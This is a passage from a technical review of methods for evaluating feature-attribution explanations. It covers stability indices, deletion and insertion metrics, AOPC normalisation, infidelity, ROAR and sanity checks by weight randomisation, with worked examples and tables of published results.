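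Averaging alone does not make exactly interchangeable features tie. The average over 25 models still favours one of the two features, and either is equally likely to come out ahead, as with a single model, but the margin is smaller. The paper's proof that they tie requires each feature to dominate in the same number of models, which is impossible with two features and 25 models. In practice, the analyst uses a statistical test, dividing the average gap between the two features by its standard error and treating them as tied if the result is below 1.96.

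Features that differ slightly can require many models. To keep reversals below 5 per cent, the paper derives a minimum of

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. For the closest pair in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. With 25 models, that pair still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time, although the paper's summary promises less than 1 per cent from 25 models upwards.

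Conditional averaging does not prevent reversals either, but it can make them less important. Suppose the model is $2x_1 + x_2$, the features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is $(1, 1)$. The interventional scores are 2 and 1, while the conditional scores are 1.55 and 1.45. Swapping the weights reverses both rankings, but each conditional score changes by only 0.1. A user who saw the scores would notice that the features were nearly equal, which a ranking would hide.

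### Whether disagreement is an error

The models $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ use their inputs differently, so different rankings are correct for them. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a lender whose refusal notice lists income under one random seed and debt-to-income ratio under another, and it calls SHAP audits of such features a coin flip. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same exact method and baseline will get the same scores. Their scores will differ only if each auditor trains a new model. The applicant needs an explanation of the model that rejected her application, and an average over 25 other models could misrepresent what that model did. The average is better suited to a researcher who wants to know which features are useful for predicting the outcome in general, because how a single model weights two correlated features may be an accident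 of training.

But some differences in ranking don't correspond to any difference in how the models behave. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, looked for these with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows, which checks whether outputs are related to each other as they should be. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices with eight features and one of wine quality ratings with eleven. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 models for housing, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine, a mixture of boosted trees and forests. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the SHAP and LIME scores.

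The table shows how often each expected relation failed. The second and third rows count only the pairs of models to which the relation applies.

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
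| If their top features differ, each model responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Shifting a low-scoring feature changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The responses to the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation directly tests whether disagreement between rankings reflects differences in the models' behaviour. With SHAP, two models had different top features in only 10 per cent of comparisons on housing and 12 per cent on wine, and in most of those cases the models' responses did not differ in the way the rankings suggested. The relation requires two conditions to hold, so unrelated rankings would fail it about three times in four, and the observed failure rates are close to that. Spieker and colleagues infer that differences between explanations within such sets are often artefacts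 of the explanation method.

Whether that inference holds depends on what the test is meant to measure. As the previous section showed, a SHAP score does not necessarily predict how a model responds to a change. Two models could therefore have different SHAP scores but respond alike to the chosen shift. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation is a reason for further analysis, not necessarily a failure of the method.

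LIME almost always gave the models the same top feature. On the wine dataset, two models' top features differed in less than 1 per cent of comparisons. This could mean that one feature dominates in all 27 models. It could also mean that LIME's simple linear fit hides differences between them, in which case its greater agreement is a defect. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right.

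### Stable scores that say nothing about the model

A user who has seen rankings change may prefer the method whose rankings change least. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a metric for this stability, the Explanation Reliability Index. It is computed as $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change, so an explanation that never changes scores 1. Their four axioms require explanations to change little under slight input noise, slight model updates and slight shifts in the data, and to treat redundant features consistently.

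Suppose a program draws a list of random numbers once and returns the same list for every applicant and every model. Noise, updates and shifts in the data cannot change the list, so it satisfies three of the four axioms without using the model. Sengupta and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the redundancy axiom is independent of the others. They add a fixed, uneven vector to a well-behaved explanation and show that only this axiom fails. If the original explanation is zero for every feature, adding the vector produces the program's fixed list.

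The list fails the redundancy axiom because it gives two copies of the same feature different scores. A list that gives every feature the same score passes all four axioms but is equally useless. The redundancy axiom can also penalise an accurate explanation. For the earlier model that read one feature and ignored its exact copy, interventional scores correctly gave the copy a score of zero. The paper's working version of the test is more lenient. It deletes the copy's score and checks whether the remaining scores match the explanation of the input without the copy, so even the first list can pass.

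Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that a constant explanation gets the top reliability score. They also tested usefulness by training a linear model on the features that each method ranked highest. The model explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the outcome with gradient times input, and none with the constant explanation. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 on stability from one time step to the next, compared with 1 for the constant explanation.

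In Sengupta and colleagues' main comparison, random scores drifted less between time steps than SHAP or Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, which cover brain recordings, human activity and electricity demand. On electricity demand, the drift was 0.006 for random scores, 0.88 for SHAP and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients. Other entries also call for caution, because the best result comes from their own method, which has zero drift by construction, and one of SHAP's reported drifts is negative, which is impossible for an average distance.

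They describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. One of their own theorems limits the claim that it is necessary. If a model's output jumps at some point, an explanation that reflects large changes in the output must also jump there. For example, a loan model that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 should have different explanations at 599 and 600, and a method that gave the same explanation for both would obscure the rule.

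For models without jumps, we can prove some stability for attributions that work by removing features. Suppose that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and that the method replaces missing features with a fixed baseline or with interventional draws. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the replacements stay the same, so each value $v(S)$ changes by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$. A Shapley value averages differences between two such values, which gives

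$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')| \le 2L\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The same bound holds for blanking out one feature at a time, which uses only one of these differences. Conditional averaging needs another assumption, because changing the known features also changes which cases enter the average.

By a similar argument, if two models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input the method evaluates, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Two models that agree on every real case therefore get the same conditional scores, but their interventional scores can differ, as in the earlier copied-feature example. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this bound, because two models with the same average error can still give very different outputs for the same applicant.

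## Metrics that remove features and measure the change in output

A constant explanation can get a top stability score because the test doesn't compare it with the model. Removal-based metrics make that comparison. The evaluator removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes a version of this test as the most popular way to estimate faithfulness.

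### Curves, averages and single cuts

Let $x_{-A}$ be the input after the evaluator replaces the features in a set $A$ with something meant to be uninformative, such as black pixels, a placeholder word or an average value. A deletion curve starts at $f(x)$. The evaluator removes the features one at a time, highest attribution first, and records the output after each step. The output should fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. The output should rise early, so a large area is better.

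If insertion and deletion use the same replacement values, reading an insertion curve backwards gives the deletion curve for the reverse ranking. Restoring the top $k$ features leaves only the lowest-ranked ones missing, which produces the same input as removing those features from the original.

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, reduces a deletion curve to one number. If $R_k$ is the set of the first $k$ features removed and $N$ is the number of features, then

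$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-R_k})\bigr],$$

which is the average fall in the output over all the steps. Take the model $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, and set removed features to zero. Removing $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ produces falls of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so the AOPC is $2.3/3 = 0.767$. The reverse order produces falls of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so the AOPC is $1.7/3 = 0.567$. Every other order scores somewhere in between.

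Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two faithfulness metrics of the ERASER benchmark for language models, were designed for rationales. If $E$ is the rationale, $\bar E$ is the rest of the input and $f$ is the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the full input, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-E}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{-\bar E}).$$

Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent confident that a film review is positive. If its confidence drops to 50 per cent without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.4. If its confidence is 85 per cent given only the rationale, sufficiency is 0.05.

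Papers use these names differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for the AOPC with the highest-ranked features removed first, and "sufficiency" for the AOPC with the lowest-ranked removed first. By this definition, the correct attribution for the three-feature model has a sufficiency of 0.567, which looks poor because lower is better.

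### Infidelity and the choice of perturbations

The metrics above use only the order of the features (or which ones are in the rationale). Infidelity also tests the sizes of the scores. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, give the formula

$$\text{infidelity} = E_{\pi}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i (x_i - \pi(x)_i)\,\phi_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(\pi(x))\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

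where $\pi$ is a random change to the input. The sum is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the other bracket is the change that actually occurs. The formula treats $\phi_i$ as an effect per unit of feature $i$, as a gradient is. Contributions, such as those from Integrated Gradients, need dividing by the feature's distance from the baseline first.

The best possible attribution depends on $\pi$. In the earlier example of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, if $\pi$ adds a little noise, the output stays at 1, so $\phi = 0$ has an infidelity of zero. If $\pi$ replaces the input with a baseline of zero, the output falls by 1 while the input falls by 2. The best attribution is then $\phi = 1/2$, with an infidelity of zero, while $\phi = 0$ has an infidelity of 1.

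Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that, in general, the attribution that best fits the model on the evaluator's perturbed inputs gets the best score, so the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. With squared error and Gaussian noise, the best-scoring attribution is a form of LIME, which approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the perturbations instead replace feature values with dataset averages, with suitable weights, the best-scoring attribution is SHAP.

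Infidelity also needs many model runs, because it averages over random perturbations. On skin-lesion images, Iselborn and colleagues found that sampling uncertainty made it hard to tell attribution methods apart without large samples. Their evaluation with 640 perturbations averaged 82 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about ten minutes for a removal test that uses 40 model runs and no random sampling.

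Removal tests are also biased toward attributions that measure each feature's contribution to the output. Iselborn and colleagues applied one to linear models, whose gradients describe exactly how the output responds to each feature, and the gradients scored barely better than random numbers. To see why, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with input $(0.1, 2)$ and a baseline of zero. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by only 0.3, while removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. The gradient's order therefore has an AOPC of 1.3, and the opposite order has 2.15. The low score correctly shows that the gradient ranks contributions poorly, but the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature.

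Iselborn and colleagues modified the test to grade methods that describe local responses. Their version accounts for the attribution's sign and the direction in which each feature moves. The gradient then scored well above the other methods on the linear models. DeepLiftSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, often scored below random numbers on the credit dataset.

### When the altered input is strange

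A fall in the output is meant to show that the model has lost information it was using, but the output may fall instead because the altered input is out-of-distribution, like a photograph with parts blacked out. The missingness bias in the brain-scan classifier is one example.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels in photographs, leaving most of the content visible. Two image classifiers still changed their predictions, whether the pixels were deleted, blurred or replaced with the average colour. Cohen and colleagues then measured how far a test using each alteration separated real attribution methods from a random ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the image classifier VGG, the average gap was 0.18 with deletion, 0.42 with blurring and 0.10 with the average colour. For AlexNet, which they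 used to tell cats from dogs, deletion gave the largest gap, at 0.32, and the average colour gave 0.07.

The strangeness of the altered images may favor some methods over others. SmoothGrad ranked first in the standard tests on the three convolutional networks, but the pixels it scored highly were scattered across the image. Cohen and colleagues suspect that removing scattered pixels disrupts an image more than removing a compact region. If so, a method could rank first by selecting pixels whose removal damages the whole image, even if the model had not relied on them.

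Time series have the same problem. In some of Šimić and colleagues' initial experiments, minimal changes reduced the probability of the predicted class from 1 to 0, regardless of how relevant the altered features were. An evaluator who removed only the highest-ranked features would have counted that drop as a success for the attribution method. Removing the lowest-ranked features first reveals the error, because the output falls almost as quickly. The same researchers had warned in *Perturbation Effect* (2022) that the usual metric misleads when it leaves out the low-ranked features.

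Their remedy uses two scores. The first measures the gap between the highest-first and lowest-first curves, with more weight on early differences. The second, the perturbation effect size, measures how consistently a method separates important from unimportant features. They tested 12 attribution methods on five types of network, using 23 ways of altering the data, and found that no alteration was best in every case. The right choice depended on what the model had learned as well as on the data, so they recommend using several. Comparing the two curves exposes a bad replacement, but it doesn't make the altered inputs more realistic.

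Cohen and colleagues tried to fix the inputs by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the highest-ranked 10 to 50 per cent of an image with content from the class that the model considered second most likely. The attribution scores higher if the prediction switches to that class. On the three convolutional networks, this test separated real methods from random rankings better than the standard tests did. On a vision transformer, blurring the highest-ranked regions or filling them with the average colour worked about as well.

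Repainting removes information, but it also adds some. The generator may paint a convincing new animal in a region the model had ignored, and the new animal may change the prediction. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 50 per cent because, beyond that, the generator often just added another object. They also weight each success by how the same attribution method explains the repainted image, so the method partly determines its own score. The test works only for classes the generator can draw.

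### Retraining and the shape of the mask

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the modified data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with features removed, a fall in accuracy is better evidence of lost information.

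But Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. For the earlier model that reads $x_1$ and ignores its exact copy $x_2$, a correct attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit. After the evaluator removes $x_1$, the retrained model can learn to use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so $x_1$ appears unimportant even though the attribution was correct. Šimić and colleagues add that retraining is unrealistic for someone who wants to choose an attribution method for an existing model. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing 12 methods at ten levels of removal requires 120 training runs.

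Hase and colleagues suggested adding randomly masked copies of the examples to the training data from the start. This takes one training run, and the evaluator can test the same model she explains. However, she has to control the training to do this. The masks that attributions produce may also look quite unlike random ones.

Retraining can also let the shape of the mask leak the label. Suppose an attribution for a handwritten 1 correctly highlights the stroke, and the evaluator paints those pixels grey. This leaves a grey patch in the shape of a 1. A retrained classifier can learn to recognize the patch, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution gets a bad score. In a test that keeps only the highlighted parts, the same leak would improve the score. An attribution that always highlighted the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other would identify the class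 perfectly, even if the pixels there were blank.

A successor called "remove and debias" is meant to hide which features were removed. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used a modified version to test 12 attribution methods on classifiers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They replaced the highest-ranked points, in steps of 1 per cent up to 30 per cent of the recording, with values interpolated from neighbouring points. They added a little random noise so that the replacements would not follow a simple rule. After each step, they ran the classifiers without retraining them.

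Interpolation makes the mask harder to see, but it can restore what the evaluator meant to remove. In recordings with 500 points per second, the neighbours of a single missing point give a good estimate of its value, but interpolating across a long gap loses the peaks. The test may therefore favour attributions that select continuous stretches rather than scattered points, the opposite of the bias that Cohen and colleagues suspect in images.

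EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked inputs with their true labels. A rationale passes if the evaluator model can predict the label from it almost as accurately as the original model can from the full input. The test is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the prediction. Hsia and colleagues built such rationales for film reviews from the predicted labels and word frequencies in the training data, without checking how the model used any word. The evaluator model was 83.7 per cent accurate with rationales of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and 92.4 per cent accurate with 100 tokens. The original model scored 92.5 per cent on the full reviews, so neither drop reached the 10 per cent threshold that Hsia and colleagues set for detecting such rationales.

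Testing a passage on a second model can show that the passage contains evidence for the label, but not that the first model used that evidence. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* has the same limit, because it scores explanations by how much the accuracy of a committee of independent classifiers drops when the data is changed as the explanations suggest.

### Scores from different models

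Even with harmless replacements, a removal score depends on how the model combines its features. The additive model above had an AOPC of 0.767 with a perfect ranking. Two other models also output 1 when all three features are present and 0 when none is. The first outputs 1 only when all three are present, so its output falls to 0 at the first removal. The second outputs 1 when any feature is present, so its output stays at 1 until the last removal.

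| Model | AOPC, worst order | AOPC, best order |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$ | 0.567 | 0.767 |
| needs all three features | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| needs any one feature | 0.333 | 0.333 |

For the model that needs all three features, a random ranking gets a better score than a perfect ranking does for the additive model. Someone who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the first model's explanation is more faithful.

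Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models, some of them to argue that a training technique made models easier to explain. To see how much the limits vary, they removed the features of short Yelp reviews in every possible order. The highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

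Their remedy, Normalized AOPC, rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

(The paper's algorithm uses the version above, but the equation in its main text has the upper limit in the numerator, apparently a misprint.) In the additive model, the best order now scores 1 and the worst 0. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2$, which has an AOPC of 0.733, scores 0.83. In the other two models, the formula divides zero by zero, which is awkward for software but reasonable, because no order of removal is better than any other.

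Edin and colleagues tested 12 language models and eight attribution methods on five datasets. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
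| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed the ranking of the models but mostly preserved the ranking of the attribution methods within a model. It cannot change the methods' ranking on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number. Their ranking can change only when the evaluator averages over many inputs, because normalisation gives more weight to inputs on which the limits are close together.

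Normalisation did not remove all differences between models. For DecompX, the best attribution method on the longer Yelp reviews, normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 with a BERT model and 0.44 with a RoBERTa model, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, for instance because its features interact more, but they did not verify this.

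Finding the exact limits soon becomes impractical because 12 features have 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues also offer a beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders at each step. It needs about $BN^2$ model runs. With $B = 5$, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a high-end graphics processor. On AG-News, a news dataset, the limits became stable only at $B = 1{,}000$. If the search misses the true maximum, a good attribution can score above 1.

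All these models belong to the BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, which date from 2018 and 2019. The arithmetic of the toy examples applies to any model, but the size of the effect could differ in current language models. The search would also take more computation, since even the small beam would require 500 million model runs for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

### Better scores for the same explanations

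Hsia and colleagues showed that a metric can improve while the explanations stay the same, which should not happen if it measures the quality of explanations. They kept a model's predictions on ordinary inputs, and the explanations of those predictions, fixed. They changed only how the model responded to the incomplete inputs that the metric uses. The rationale was always the top 10 per cent of tokens. The table shows their results on film reviews, with sufficiency converted to the definition above, where lower is better.

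| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The model's score for predicting the reviews' labels stayed at 92.4. Random tokens ended with much higher comprehensiveness than any genuine method had at the start. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73.

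Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve. On average, the original model was already 85.8 per cent confident when it saw only the rationale, and still 77.7 per cent confident without it. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals $f(x_{-\bar E}) - f(x_{-E})$, a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The altered model reached this maximum for LIME on BoolQ.

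The experiment shows that the score can depend on behaviour that users never encounter. Even if nobody would build such a model in practice, ordinary design choices can also change that behaviour. Training on masked text, for instance, makes a model respond differently to fragments. Hsia and colleagues add that a benchmark exists to be optimised, as when researchers competing to reduce errors on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had to build better vision systems. Optimising comprehensiveness, however, need not produce better explanations.

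Rawal and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two metrics for tabular data. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average absolute change in the output when the evaluator adds noise to the top-ranked features. PGU does the same for the lowest-ranked features, so a lower PGU is better. In a comparison of seven attribution methods on four datasets, a method that assigned scores at random ranked particularly well on both metrics.

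One reason is that PGI depends on the amount of noise. In an example from the same paper, a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and does not use $x_2$. At the input $(2, 2)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes $x_1$ below zero only about three times in 100,000. The correct explanation, $x_1$, therefore has a PGI of almost zero, and the wrong one, $x_2$, has a PGI of exactly zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the correct explanation scores 0.16, but many of the altered inputs are then unlike any real case.

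Rawal and colleagues also tested models designed to hide discrimination. In real cases these models based their decisions on sex or race, but they were built to mislead SHAP or LIME into attributing those decisions to a harmless feature. The researchers compared explanations that named the true cause with explanations that named the harmless feature. In ten such tests, PGI failed to score the true explanations better three times, and PGU failed seven times.

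Their alternative, AXE, doesn't alter inputs. For each case, it takes the top-ranked features, finds the real cases with the most similar values on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original case. AXE preferred the true explanation in all ten tests. The tests suited AXE because it uses only real cases, and the protected feature did decide the outcome on those.

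AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the copied-feature example, naming $x_1$ or $x_2$ would get the same AXE score, although the model never uses $x_2$. A method could also choose, for each case, whichever feature happens to have neighbours with the right prediction. This is similar to the weakness that Hsia and colleagues exposed in EVAL-X.

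### The case for removal

Despite these failures, removal is still the most direct test. An attribution that ranks debt first implies that the model's output depends on debt, and an evaluator can check this by changing the debt and running the model again. She doesn't need human labels, a list of true contributions or a second model. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to query the model directly.

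Edin and colleagues respond to the complaint that removal produces nonsense. They argue that an altered text may look meaningless to a person and still test faithfulness just as well, since faithfulness concerns the model and not the reader. This answers the objection about human readers but not the one about the model's training, because the model's output on a strange input may reveal little about how it handled the original.

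The results on normalisation are the best support for removal metrics. If the evaluator keeps the model, inputs and replacement values the same, differences between models cannot affect the comparison, and rescaling mostly preserves the order of the attribution methods. The evaluator can then remove features in random order, or lowest-ranked first, to check whether the output falls whichever features are removed. Šimić and colleagues cite Schlegel and colleagues, who concluded that such tests are effective for time series but also found that the choice of replacement values significantly affects the results.

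Removal metrics directly measure the change in output only for the combinations of features that the evaluator removes. With 20 features, a deletion curve tests 20 of the roughly one million possible sets of removed features. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect, and the curve shows their importance only after both are removed.

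## Tests in which the right result is known in advance

A removal test has no correct score to compare its result with, so some researchers have looked for cases in which they know beforehand how a correct attribution must behave. The easiest way to create such a case is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. If an attribution describes what the network has learned, it should then change.

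### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the model test, they replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, from the output layer down. After each step, they computed a new map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

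Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, failed in the same way. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model.

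Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, the bird in one test photograph was still visible in both methods' maps. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

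Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the map of any network. The weights determine which of the digit's pixels count for or against the prediction, and random weights scramble the signs of their scores. An analyst who looks only at brightness could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

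Passing the tests shows only that an attribution depends on the model. Suppose a program used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and drew its maps from the output. It would pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but its maps would explain nothing. Researchers sometimes infer more than this from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the model test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which does not follow.

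### When the two maps ought to look alike

An attribution method that is sensitive to the model can also fail a test that compares its maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and the random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can be similar.

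They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The probability is that of task $t$ given the image. The original test corresponds to using only the ordinary task.

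For their first new task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Given an ordinary whole digit, guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In a second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both were 99 per cent accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

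The third experiment placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the object that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from a network without this training highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed all three experiments, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

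Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than average similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The examples don't help someone who is debugging an ordinary photo classifier and gets nearly the same map from the trained network as from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt whether such a weak condition can distinguish between the methods in use.

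### Layer order, noise and two revisions

Other critics have questioned how the test randomises a network and compares the maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* addresses tests that start randomising at the output layer. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarises the objections.

Randomising from the output end leaves the lower layers intact, so they still pass on the features they have learned. Suppose they pass two features, with values of 10 and 0.1, to the top layer, which multiplies each by a weight drawn at random from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The first feature contributes more to the output in over 99 per cent of draws. An accurate attribution will therefore still rank it first, and the test will penalise the attribution for changing too little. Networks with skip connections,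 which carry signals past some layers unchanged, preserve even more. The critics recommend starting from the input end or comparing maps only after randomising every layer.

Another objection is that the usual similarity measures favor noisy maps. Two maps of unrelated noise have a correlation near zero, which is the ideal result in this test. Plain gradients are often noisy, so part of their apparent success may come from the noise. The result also depends on how the evaluator prepares the maps. Ignoring signs discards information, as the results for Integrated Gradients show, and rescaling each map by its highest and lowest values makes the comparison depend on a few extreme pixels.

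Hedström and colleagues propose two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, smooth MPRT, averages the attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. On two networks trained on ImageNet, this made the gradient-based methods look worse but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on the other. Noise therefore accounts for some of the original differences between methods, but not most of the gap.

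Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original attribution, $\hat e$ is the attribution for the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over the bins. A rise counts as success, on the reasoning that a random network's explanation should contain less information. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none reached the level of pure noise after full randomisation, which they interpret as poor performance by all ten.

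That interpretation is questionable because a random network still computes a definite function, and a correct attribution for that function need not look like noise. If a linear model's trained weights already look like random draws, new random weights will produce a similar histogram, so even its exact gradient would score about zero.

### Random numbers as a contestant

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) applies ten evaluation metrics to five attribution methods and to random numbers as a control. The models classified land cover in three collections of satellite and aerial images. The table compares the random numbers with the best of the five methods on five of the metrics. Higher values are better on all five.

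| Metric | BigEarthNet: random | Best real | DeepGlobe: random | Best real | Five Billion Pixels: random | Best real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random logit | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
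| Iterative removal of features | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

The random logit test compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class, and gives a better score the more they differ. Two sets of random numbers differ almost completely, so the control, which used random maps, averaged 0.97 and scored better than every real method on all three datasets. The test can also give accurate maps poor scores. Ships usually appear with sea, so a model may use the same water as evidence for both classes, and correct maps for the two would overlap.

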